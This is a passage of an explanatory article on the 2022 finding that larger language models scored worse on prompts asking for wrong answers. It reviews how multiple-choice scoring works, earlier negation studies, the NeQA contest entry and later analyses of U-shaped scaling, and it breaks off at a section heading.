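# Larger language models and negated prompts: the 2022 result of Jang, Ye and Seo and its reassessment

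## Background: prompts, model size and negation before September 2022

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. People give it a task by writing an instruction, called a prompt. A negated prompt asks for a wrong or unnatural answer, as in "Complete the sentence with an inappropriate ending". Jang, Ye and Seo, in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (September 2022), reported that larger models did worse on such prompts than smaller ones. The result stood out because almost everything else about language models seemed to improve with size. The work leading up to it dates from 2019 to 2022, and later systems have since overtaken all the models involved.

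### How a prompt becomes a test score

A GPT-type model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute these probabilities, until the probabilities fit a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Researchers call this stage pretraining because it aims at no particular task. Someone can then give the model a task by writing it out as text for the model to continue.

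Marking free-form continuations is awkward (many different sentences can be equally right), so researchers often turn the task into multiple choice. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, lay out the usual procedure. The tester attaches one option to the end of the prompt, runs the model over the whole string, and reads off the probability the model gave to each token of the option in turn. Adding up the logarithms gives the option's score. For a prompt *x* and an option *y* made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

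$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The tester does this for every option, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

For example, a model might be given the prompt "Complete the sentence with an appropriate ending. The street was wet because", with the options "it rained" and "he sneezed". If the model gives "it" a probability of 0.4 and then "rained" 0.1 (the figures are invented), the first option gets 0.04, a log score of about −3.2. If "he" gets 0.1 and then "sneezed" 0.001, the second option gets 0.0001, or about −9.2. The model's answer is therefore "it rained", which is marked correct. The model has not written anything, and other endings might have had a higher probability than either option.

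Changing "an appropriate" to "an inappropriate" makes "he sneezed" the correct answer. The model is then marked correct only if it reverses the other answer's 400-to-1 lead in probability. If the new wording cuts that lead to 50 to 1, the model has responded quite strongly to the negation but still scores zero.

Small choices in this procedure can change the result. Each extra token lowers an option's total, so raw scores favour short options. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly corrected for this by comparing scores per token. An option can also lose because the model spreads its probability over other wordings of the same answer, the problem that gave *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) its title. Prompt layout also matters a lot. On one set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues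 found that switching from one common prompt style to another raised Mistral-7B's score from 50% to 72% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38% to 27%. Comparing two models on one fixed prompt can therefore even rank them in the wrong order. Many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its probabilities, so outsiders cannot run this kind of test on it.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and the models of 2022

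Brown and colleagues settled much of the vocabulary. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction. In few-shot prompting, it also gets some worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. Neither method changes the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning updates them by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task, usually thousands or more.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that aims to make a model follow instructions for tasks it has not met. Sanh, Webson and colleagues introduced an early example, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They rewrote a large collection of existing datasets as prompts in many different wordings, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on some types of task, and tested it on types left out of training. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of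 the size. OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions using human feedback.

The two families of plain pretrained models in the 2022 experiment were GPT-3 and OPT. Brown and colleagues had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The family is well suited to studying the effect of size because little else was deliberately varied. Meta's OPT covers the same range. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, built it to roughly match GPT-3's sizes and performance, adopted most of GPT-3's design, and released the models so that outsiders could study them. Finding the same result in both families is some evidence that it is not peculiar to one company's model, but weaker evidence than finding it in two independent designs would be.

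### The expectation that size helps, and TruthfulQA

By 2022 researchers had good reason to expect larger models to perform better. Studies of "scaling laws" had found that error in predicting text falls smoothly as parameters, data and computation grow, and performance on other tasks seemed to improve as well. When Brown and colleagues averaged results from 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Results on individual tests were less regular. Zhang and colleagues saw erratic trends on three datasets in both GPT-3 and OPT, which they attributed to small test sets, one of which had only 56 examples.

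The best-known exception to the rule that larger models do better was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the 175-billion-parameter version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

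Lin and colleagues explained that people often write such falsehoods down, so a model that gets better at predicting human text gets better at repeating them. Their choice of questions could have biased the result against the largest GPT-3, because for just over half of the set they threw out questions that this model consistently answered correctly. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used in the filtering, showed a similar decline. A multiple-choice version of the test did too, though no model did significantly better than guessing on it. The most telling check was a set of control questions, made by changing one to three words so that each question kept its form but no longer touched on a misconception. Truthfulness on the control questions rose with size in every family.

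The smaller models scored higher for truthfulness partly because their answers were less informative. The test counted even "No comment" as truthful.

Lin and colleagues called the pattern inverse scaling, and others adopted the term. It means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or as developers train them with more computation. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to collect further cases. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), they pointed out that it is easy to create one by accident. If someone swaps the labels on simple true-or-false questions, better models will almost certainly score worse. They therefore had people check the answer keys of the winning entries.

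### Negation and misleading instructions

TruthfulQA concerned false beliefs that models learn from text. Other researchers suspected that models learned very little from text about the word "not". Most of the early evidence came from BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-3 predicts each word from only the words before it.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted negations into fill-in-the-blank statements of fact and compared models' predictions with and without them. For "Birds can ..." the larger of two BERT models ranked "fly" first, with a log probability of −0.5. For "Birds cannot ..." it again ranked "fly" first, at −0.3, so it gave the word a slightly higher probability in the false statement than in the true one. On their largest collection, about 20,000 facts, this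 model's first answer stayed the same for 45% of the statements when they were negated. Overall, BERT did slightly better than the other models they tested.

The 45% figure somewhat overstates the problem. When a model's first guess was wrong, repeating it after "not" produces a true sentence. The models also had to fill in the blank, and it is hard to say what the best ending for "The theory of relativity was not developed by ..." would be. However, neither point justifies the answer about birds.

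Kassner and Schütze suspected the cause was that negated sentences are much rarer in the training text. Their follow-up experiment fits this only partly. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorized about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of the unseen ones right, and did just as badly on positive sentences as on negative ones. Balancing the training text alone did not help, but after the model was fine-tuned to label sentences as true or false, it got every unseen sentence right.

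A cleaner test is to offer the model two endings and see which gets the higher probability. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, did this with simple sentences from a 1983 experiment on human readers, such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", each with the endings "bird" and "tree". In the affirmative sentences BERT gave the true ending the higher probability every time. In the negative sentences it never did. (The human readers in 1983 had shown something similar for an instant: a brain signal that arises about 400 milliseconds after a word also treated "bird" as the expected ending of "A robin is not a ...".)

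People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so a model that predicts text has little basis for predicting it. Ettinger therefore added 16 items from a later study, half of which a person might plausibly say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ..." with the endings "easy" and "difficult". On the plausible negative sentences, the smaller BERT ranked the true ending higher 88% of the time and the larger one always did. On the less natural ones, both again scored zero. The test sets are tiny, but the results suggest that BERT had learned common negative phrases without learning in general how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Ettinger interpreted the results in much the same way, attributing the success to how often such statements appear in the training data.

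A model that overlooks "not" might also be overlooking much of the rest of its instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested how much the content of instructions matters when a model decides whether one passage implies another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates, some of which described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that ...?"), while others described a different task ("Is this a sports news?") or inserted an irrelevant sentence about fish stock. Models of 235 million to 175 billion parameters generally did about as well with some of the misleading or irrelevant prompts as with the proper ones. When the largest GPT-3 was given 16 worked examples, only prompts with no added text did clearly worse than proper instructions.

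The GPT-3 result can be read charitably, because a sensible person given sixteen solved examples of the task might also follow them and disregard a silly instruction. That reading does not apply to T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, which Webson and Pavlick tested without any examples. T0++ was the partial exception in their study, because it did measurably better with proper instructions than with each kind of bad one. Yet it also reached 78% accuracy when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored about 53%, because all the passages were grammatical.

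The models did respond to the choice of answer words. Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on 32 examples in which "no" meant yes and "yes" meant no. This was not enough training to override the words' ordinary meanings, and ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower than when the words were used normally.

It was an open question whether the trouble with negation was limited to small models. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of the largest GPT-3, and the prompts that Webson and Pavlick gave to GPT-3 were misleading or irrelevant, not negated. Even in 2023, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues wrote in *Language models are not naysayers* that nobody had comprehensively studied negation in the larger GPT-type models. If negation was just another rare pattern in the text, a bigger model should learn it, as bigger models had learned more trivia,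 but if models failed because they favoured familiar phrases, as with the broken mirror, a bigger model might do worse.

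## The September 2022 experiment: nine tasks asked for the wrong answer

Jang and colleagues ran the missing test by giving negated prompts to models ranging from some of the smallest of the GPT type up to 175 billion parameters. They used 300 items from each of nine existing datasets, which covered commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and question answering. For each dataset, they wrote one original prompt and one negated prompt. For sentence completion, the original was "Complete the sentence with an appropriate ending" and the negated version was "Complete the sentence with an inappropriate ending". For question answering, they requested the correct answer in the original prompt and an incorrect one in the negated prompt.

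The two runs differed only in the instruction and the answer key. Under the negated prompt, any option except the right answer counted as correct. The model's answer was whichever option it gave the highest probability. A model that followed both instructions would therefore switch its answer on nearly every item it had answered correctly under the original prompt.

Jang and colleagues first tested plain pretrained versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and OPT, from 125 million parameters upwards. They then tested whether instruction tuning (in T0 and InstructGPT), worked examples in the prompts, or fine-tuning small OPT models on negated prompts would help.

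The GPT-3 sizes are estimates. OpenAI sold access to four versions, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without stating how large they were. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran all four on standard benchmarks and compared their scores with the published ones for GPT-3. The scores closely matched those of the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which EleutherAI considered suggestive but not ironclad. The exact sizes matter little here because a trend depends mainly on the order of the models, and the benchmark scores leave little doubt about the order.

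The work appeared, with its code and datasets, at a workshop on transfer learning for natural language processing. Jang, Ye and Seo also presented a second version, *Can Large Language Models Truly Follow Your Instructions?* (2022), at a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety. It describes the same tests but focuses more on what could go wrong if people rely on such models.

### The results

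As the models grew, their accuracy on negated prompts fell and their accuracy on original prompts rose by about as much, so the average of the two stayed near 50%.

None of the remedies helped much. The instruction-tuned models showed the same trend as the models without instruction tuning, even though they had been trained further to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on negated prompts raised accuracy on those prompts, but the small OPT models lost about as much accuracy on the original prompts. Few-shot GPT-3 was an exception on question answering, where its average score differed from 50%.

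Jang and colleagues also gave the test to three 13-year-olds. The best method for language models trailed them by 31.3 points on the average score.

### Why the average came out near 50%

If the models mostly ignored the difference between the prompts, the experiment's design would explain both why larger models did worse on the negated prompts and why the average stayed flat.

Suppose a model picks the same option under both prompts. Whenever that option is the right answer, the model scores on the original prompt and fails on the negated one. Whenever it is a wrong answer, the model fails on the original prompt and scores on the negated one. Every item earns exactly one mark out of two. If *A* is the model's accuracy on original prompts and *N* its accuracy on negated prompts, then

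$$N = 1 - A, \qquad \frac{A + N}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This holds for any number of options. With two options, if a model family's accuracy on the original prompts rises from 55% to 80% with size (the figures are illustrative), its accuracy on the negated prompts falls from 45% to 20%. The second curve is the first reflected about the 50% line, so it adds no information about the models.

Small models look even better on negated prompts when there are more than two options. A model that guesses among four options scores 25% on the original prompt and 75% on the negated one. As it learns the subject, its negated score can only go down unless it also starts to follow the instruction.

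Real benchmark scores illustrate how steep the fall can be. On HellaSwag, a test with four possible endings for each passage, EleutherAI measured 43.4% for Ada and 78.1% for Davinci. If the prompt had asked for a wrong ending and both models had ignored the negation, Ada would have scored 56.6% and Davinci 21.9%, a drop of almost 35 points with no difference in how the models respond to negation. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing an everyday task, the score would have dropped from 29.5% to 19.6%. The size of the drop depends on how much better the larger model is at the ordinary task.

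Models do change some of their answers, so the argument needs to cover that case too. Let *b* be the share of items that a model gets right under both prompts, and *w* the share that it gets wrong under both. An item in *b* adds two marks, an item in *w* adds none, and every other item adds one. The average score is therefore

$$\frac{A + N}{2} = \frac{2b + (1 - b - w)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b - w}{2}$$

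A model gets an item right under both prompts if it gives the right answer when asked for the right one and a wrong answer when asked for a wrong one. It gets the item wrong under both if it does the reverse. The average therefore rises above 50% only to the extent that the model gets more items right under both prompts than wrong under both. Random guessing produces both outcomes equally often, so it also averages 50%.

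The following invented cases, all with two options per item, show how little the average reveals by itself.

| What the model does | Original prompts | Negated prompts | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 80% of the answers and ignores the instruction | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Picks the option it considers worse, whatever the instruction | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Knows 80% of the answers and follows both instructions | 80% | 80% | 80% |

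An average of 50% can therefore mean that a model cannot answer the questions, or that it can answer most of them but responds as if the negation were absent. Scores of 80% on the original prompts and 20% on the negated ones are strong evidence of the second explanation, while 50% on both shows very little. A more direct measure is how often a model repeats its answer after a negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models did so in 37–71% of cases.

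The third row of the table fits the fine-tuned OPT models. If every training example rewards a wrong answer, a model can do well by learning to choose wrong answers without using the instruction. Its score on negated prompts will then rise by exactly as much as its score on original prompts falls. So the fine-tuning result does not show that small models cannot learn the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Training on a mixture of both would be a better test, because only a model that distinguished them could do well.

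The few-shot exception is harder to interpret. An average away from 50% means that GPT-3 changed some of its answers. But worked examples can show what kind of answer the tester wants even if the instruction above them has no effect on the model, so the word "incorrect" may not have caused the change.

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation for a related test, in which the negation is usually in the question rather than the instruction. If the predictions stay the same while the labels are inverted, improvement on the ordinary questions becomes decline on the negated ones. From smallest to largest, four GPT-3 models answered 44%, 47%, 61% and 76% of the ordinary questions correctly. Had they ignored every negation, they would have scored 56%, 53%, 39% and 24% on the negated versions. They actually scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%. Ignoring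 the negations therefore accounts for nearly all of the decline, though the largest model scored 9 points higher than it would have by ignoring them all, so it must have responded to some.

The decline reported in 2022 was real for users, since a larger model asked for a wrong answer more reliably gave the right one. The failure of the largest models is also well supported, because they could clearly identify many of the right answers and did not switch to wrong ones when asked. But the small models scored higher because they were less able to identify the right answers, not because they understood negation better.

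Larger models were not necessarily less sensitive to the negated wording. If the right option's lead in probability grows as models learn more, the same shift in probability from the word "inappropriate" will change fewer answers, and a somewhat larger shift may too.

### Wording and sample size

Each dataset had one negated wording, so its result may partly reflect how a given model responded to that wording. Later tests suggest that wording affects the level of the scores more than the direction of the trend. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues found that substituting words or paraphrasing their prompts left the shape of the trend much the same, while larger changes, such as adding a hint about which words signal negation, could alter it.

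Truong and colleagues had models of 125 million to about 6 billion parameters complete 3,360 negated statements, such as "An expectorant isn't a type of ...". They measured how much weight the models' top predictions gave to words that would make the statement false. With the plain wording, this error rate rose with model size but stayed below 0.15. Putting the affirmative sentence first ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ...") raised it sharply, because the models tended to repeat the word they had just read. Linking the two sentences with "Therefore" did not help, and it made the largest model worse.

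Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation, but their measure has the same weakness as accuracy on negated prompts. A small model that has not learned what an expectorant is will seldom complete the sentence with "medicine", and it scores better as a result. They noted a related problem in a test of antonyms, where a model could avoid all the listed wrong words by producing an unrelated word. Their results are therefore good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that sensitivity falls with size.

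Jang and colleagues negated their prompts by using words such as "incorrect" and "unnatural" in the instruction, not by inserting "not" into a sentence. Results from one form may not carry over to the other. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues later saw no clear inverse scaling when the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or "in-" within the question. Asking for an unnatural ending is also an odd request, whereas "A robin is not a tree" is a plain statement of fact.

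A model could fail the 2022 test without having any special trouble with negation. It may pick the right answer from the question and options alone, ignoring "incorrect" along with the rest of the instruction. Webson and Pavlick had already found that models could do well when given instructions for a different task. Scores under the original and negated instructions do not show whether a model misreads one word or hardly uses the instruction at all. A run with no instruction would help, because a model that scored the same without the original instruction probably made little use of it.

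The number of items is less of a worry. For a true accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error on 300 items is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} \approx 0.057$$

or about 6 points either way. A difference of a few points between two neighbouring model sizes on one dataset therefore means little. Across all nine datasets there are 2,700 items, which brings the margin down to about 2 points, and a decline that recurs in two model families is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The average score can be more stable still. If a model never changes its answer, its average is exactly 50% on any sample, however small.

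### The human comparison

Three 13-year-olds are too few to show how much people differ on this test. The 31.3-point gap suggests that the task is easy for someone who knows the answers and reads the instruction, but it does not measure human ability well enough to judge when a model has caught up.

It was still reasonable to ask people, because researchers often assume what people would do. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested their own assumptions in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, two years after *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* They collected responses from 597 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the 504 who had not rushed. Each person first saw a single item, made up of a passage, an instruction and a second sentence, and answered yes or no. The usual task with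 such material is to say whether the passage implies the sentence. Some instructions asked for something else, such as whether the sentence had the same meaning as the passage. For these, the researchers chose items where the literal task and the usual one had opposite answers. The test is therefore similar to the negated prompts, which also call for the opposite of the familiar task's answer.

People tended to do what the instruction asked. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, often did the usual task regardless, and so did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, but its behaviour varied a lot between instructions. When the instruction asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people followed it every time, while GPT-4 always did the usual task.

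This supports the direction of the gap in the 2022 study, with a much larger group of adults. But people also had a default task: when an irrelevant remark about Middle English replaced the instruction, they ignored it and judged whether the passage implied the sentence, with 79% accuracy. The models scored between 67% and 83%. Ignoring part of a prompt therefore doesn't by itself show that a model reads differently from a person. It matters whether the ignored part asked for something that could be done, as a request for an incorrect answer clearly does.

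The same study gives a reason not to take near-perfect human scores for granted. Webson and colleagues followed the first item with controls, including two more items with misleading instructions. Only 238 of the 504 people followed the instruction correctly on both. In a small pilot, people who had never taken part in language research seemed to take instructions more literally than a group not screened for experience. Three schoolchildren who know they are taking a test could easily score higher or lower than a typical adult doing paid tasks online.

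### The proposed cause and the warning

Jang and colleagues conjectured that negated text is too rare in the training data for models to learn from it, and thought that rebalancing the data was infeasible. The conjecture is plausible, because web pages contain many questions followed by right answers and very few requests for a wrong one. But rarity could explain only why models failed to respond to the negated prompts. Given that failure, scores fell with size because larger models knew more of the right answers.

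The evidence available in 2022 was mixed. In Kassner and Schütze's experiment with an artificial language, balancing the text had not been enough, but fine-tuning afterwards had been, which also suggests that nobody would have to rebalance a whole web-sized collection. (A 2023 simulation with small models, by Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, tested the conjecture more directly and found that the share of negated text does affect the trend.)

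The abstract of the paper's second version ends with a warning of "catastrophic consequences" if people give language models real-world responsibilities too early. The nine tasks did not measure such consequences, since the models only chose between endings and answers and took no actions. The results are still relevant to the warning because people who delegate work need to be able to say what they do not want, and the models of 2022 could fail to follow such a request while appearing competent at the task. A larger model would have been more misleading than a smaller one, because its better performance on ordinary requests would have given users more reason to trust it with negated ones.

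## 2022 and 2023: the downward trend turns upward on negated questions

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the nine original tasks on larger or later models. The evidence that the trend can turn upward comes from related tests, mainly NeQA, an entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize. McKenzie and colleagues ran this contest to collect cases of inverse scaling. According to the organizers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the first round closed on August 27, 2022, about a month before Jang and colleagues posted their paper.

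Entrants had to submit at least 300 test items, an argument for the task's importance and a plot of GPT-3's results. The organizers then ran the entries on other model series, some of them unreleased, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They chose 11 winners from 99 submissions over two rounds and gave each a third prize of $5,000. No entry won a larger prize, often because it did not show that failing the task would matter much in practice.

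Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang won one of the first-round prizes with NeQA, a test of 300 negated questions. They took an existing set of multiple-choice questions, kept those containing "is", and added "not" after that word. One item reads "A beagle is not a type of ...?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". The wording is odd, but paid workers who checked a sample agreed with the answer key 98% of the time.

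NeQA avoids one weakness of the 2022 design, in which ignorance could raise a model's score when a question had more than two options. Each NeQA question has two options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 50% and is unlikely to score well below that through ignorance alone. To score that low, a model has to know that a beagle is a dog and still answer "dog" when asked what a beagle is not.

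McKenzie and colleagues found that small models scored close to 50%, which is chance, and that many series dropped below it once training took more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, about the amount used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most series did worst at their largest size. Anthropic's models all fell below chance, including those tuned to act as assistants, although the organizers did not rewrite the questions as dialogue, the format those models were designed for. Worked examples lowered the larger Anthropic models' accuracy. The organizers also tested 15 snapshots of Anthropic's plain models from different points in training, and accuracy on NeQA fell as training went on at every model size.

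### Distractor tasks and the PaLM results

McKenzie and colleagues attributed the decline to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the intended one. In NeQA the distractor is the question without "not". Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Somewhat larger models can answer the plain question but ignore the negation, so they are confidently wrong. If still larger models also learn to handle the negation, accuracy should rise again, making the curve U-shaped.

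This account allows for an upturn but doesn't specify when it will happen, so it is compatible with a decline that continues through every model tested so far. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, looked for the upturn in PaLM, a Google model family. The largest PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and its training took about four and a half times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven winning tasks, including NeQA, accuracy fell and then rose. One task improved throughout, and four still showed inverse scaling.

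An early draft by Wei and colleagues used altered prompts. Ethan Perez, one of the prize's organizers, objected that some of the changes, such as adding a worked example, made the tasks easier. Wei and colleagues then switched to the contest's exact prompts. This reduced the number of U-shaped tasks among the four first-round winners from three to two, but the general finding held.

The U-shaped result is weak for NeQA. McKenzie and colleagues replied that the largest PaLM model improved only slightly and still scored below the smallest one. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that the best PaLM model was still near chance on this task. They tested only four sizes, so the upturn depends on very few points, and a small rise on 300 questions could be partly luck. The result shows that the decline did not simply continue, but not that a very large model could answer negated questions.

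The contest also introduced a selection effect, because it rewarded tasks on which performance was still getting worse at the largest models available. If many tasks have a turning point, such a contest will tend to pick those whose turning point lies just beyond those models, and the trend on a surprising number of them will then seem to reverse at the next larger model.

### Two skills in one score

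Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues tried to explain the shape of the curve by splitting NeQA into two skills: answering the plain question, and noticing that the negated question is different. They built a larger version of NeQA, with 1,718 questions, partly from the negated statements of Kassner and Schütze. Let *t*₁ be a model's accuracy on the plain questions and *s*₂ the probability that it treats a negated question differently from the plain one. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

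$$t = t_1 s_2 + (1 - t_1)(1 - s_2)$$

The first term covers cases where the model would answer the plain question correctly and switches to the other option, which is right for the negated question. The second covers cases where it would answer the plain question incorrectly and does not switch, so its answer is now right. The formula assumes that there are two options and that a model is equally likely to take the negation into account whether or not it would answer the plain question correctly.

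Measuring both skills from one half makes the result easier to see:

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + 2\left(t_1 - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(s_2 - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Every gain in knowledge lowers the score when *s*₂ is below one half, because the last bracket is then negative, and raises it when *s*₂ is above one half. A model that knows the answers to 90% of the plain questions scores 10% on the negated ones when *s*₂ is 0, 50% when it is 0.5, and 90% when it is 1. For a model that knows 60% of the answers, the scores are 40%, 50% and 60%. The 2022 experiment showed the pattern for *s*₂ = 0, where the score on negated questions is 100% minus the score on plain ones.

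The curve is U-shaped if knowledge grows steadily while *s*₂ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. The score starts at 50% and falls as the model learns more plain answers. It turns upward when *s*₂ climbs fast enough to outweigh the effect of further knowledge, and returns to 50% when *s*₂ reaches one half. A model family shows only the decline if its largest model comes before the turn, and only the improvement if its smallest model comes after it.

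Zhang and colleagues tested models on 100 questions drawn at random from 944 for which larger models clearly did better on the plain version. They chose this subset to make the trends easier to see, so the slopes are steeper than on the full set. On two groups of questions they left out, larger GPT-3 models did only slightly better on the plain versions and only slightly worse on the negated ones, as expected from the formula.

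Without examples, accuracy on the negated questions fell from 54% for the smallest GPT-3 to 33% for the largest. OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 56% and 71%. Zhang and colleagues plotted these two as the rising side of a U-shaped curve, but OpenAI had not disclosed their sizes or exactly how it trained them. Both came after text-davinci-001, which scored 31%, and were trained differently from it. The upturn therefore shows that newer models did better, but does not establish that larger ones did.

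### Where the formula fails

To measure the second skill, Zhang and colleagues showed a model two sentences, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asked whether they were the same or different. Guessing gives 50%, so they rescaled the accuracy *t*₂ to run from 0 to 1:

$$s_2 = \frac{t_2 - 0.5}{0.5}$$

Their figures can be used to check the formula for each model. In the table below, *s*₂ counts as zero wherever a model did worse than guessing on the sentence pairs.

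| Model | Plain questions | Sentence pairs | Negated questions, by the formula | Negated questions, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 Ada | 44% | 49% | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 47% | 50% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 61% | 22% | 39% | 36% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 76% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
| text-davinci-001 | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| text-davinci-002 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

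The formula predicts the results of the plain GPT-3 models well, mostly because they ignored the negation, which left little else to predict. It predicts the other three models' results badly. Text-davinci-002 distinguished nearly all the sentence pairs and answered nearly all the plain questions correctly, but did only slightly better than chance when it had to combine the two tasks. With 100 questions, the margin of error is at most about 10 points, far too small to explain the 29-point gap.

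The most likely source of the problem is the sentence-pair test. In the prompts that Zhang and colleagues published, the right answer is always "different", and the sentences are always worded differently. A model could do well by answering "different" whenever the wording changes, even if it can't detect how "not" changes the meaning. A model that can detect this might still fail to apply that ability when answering a question.

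Solving the formula for *s*₂ from each measured score gives about 0.17 for GPT-3 Davinci and about 0.25, 0.57 and 0.73 for the three text-davinci models in order. These values rise fairly gradually, though sampling error alone could move each by 0.1 to 0.2. The sentence-pair scores, by contrast, jump from 51% to 95% between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which is the main evidence for the sudden "transition point" that Zhang and colleagues described. The formula is still a good explanation of why knowledge can hurt or help, but the sudden transition may reflect the sentence-pair test more than the way models answer questions.

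### How much the prompt changes

Zhang and colleagues closed most of the gap with a one-sentence hint that told the models to choose the wrong answer to the original question if a question contained a negation. Text-davinci-002 rose from 56% to 88% and text-davinci-003 from 71% to 86%. Both models were able to switch answers, but they often did not do so until the prompt explicitly told them to.

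The plain GPT-3 Davinci rose from 33% to 51% with the same hint, which is no better than guessing.

Worked examples without an explanation could lower scores sharply. Text-davinci-001 fell from 31% to 9%, and Cohere's two largest models fell from 38% to 8%, even though the examples showed negated questions with their correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggested that models learn the format of the answers from such examples more than the rule connecting questions to answers. On that view, the examples made the models better at the distractor task.

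Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, had the largest effect. Zhang and colleagues gave the models three worked examples, each answering the question without its negation and then choosing the other option. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both reached 98%, and GPT-3 Davinci reached 65%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this method produced positive scaling in all four model families, but the scores for one of them, AI21's Jurassic, were flat at 49%, 53% and 51%.

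Wei and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting gave PaLM an upward trend on NeQA, whereas the trend had stayed U-shaped with a single worked example that included no reasoning. Part of the upward slope may come from the smallest model, which has one billion parameters and which they thought was probably too limited to reason in steps. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the examples also spell out the whole procedure. A model that scores 98% can follow that procedure reliably, but the score is little evidence of whether it would respond to a "not" in an ordinary request without such instructions.

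### A test of the rarity conjecture

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation that bears on Jang and colleagues' conjecture that negated text is too rare in the training data. They took sentences labelled positive or negative in sentiment and usually followed each with "This does suggest it is good" (or "bad"), but in a small, controlled share of cases they used "This does not suggest it is ...". They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on these pairs and tested whether the models completed both kinds of sentence correctly.

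After one pass through the data, the trend on negated sentences depended on their share of the data. At 0.01%, larger models did worse. At 0.1%, the curve was U-shaped, and at 1%, larger models did better. On sentences without negation, larger models did better in every condition. After three passes, the decline at 0.01% became a U-shaped curve, and the U-shaped curve at 0.1% became steady improvement.

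Their explanation is that training reduces the average error. Rare sentences contribute little to the average at first, so a model learns the common pattern and applies it everywhere. Much of the remaining error then comes from the exceptions, which further training starts to correct.

This is good evidence that rarity can cause inverse scaling. It also makes the remedy look less hopeless than Jang and colleagues thought, because 1% is far from a balanced dataset. But the models only had to learn one sentence frame with two possible endings, whereas a general-purpose model has to handle "not", "incorrect", "unless" and other forms of negation in every kind of sentence. The simulation does not show how much negated text that would take. More training does not always help either. Anthropic's models got worse on NeQA throughout their training, presumably because they never reached the point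 where they would start to learn the exceptions.

### Size or instruction tuning

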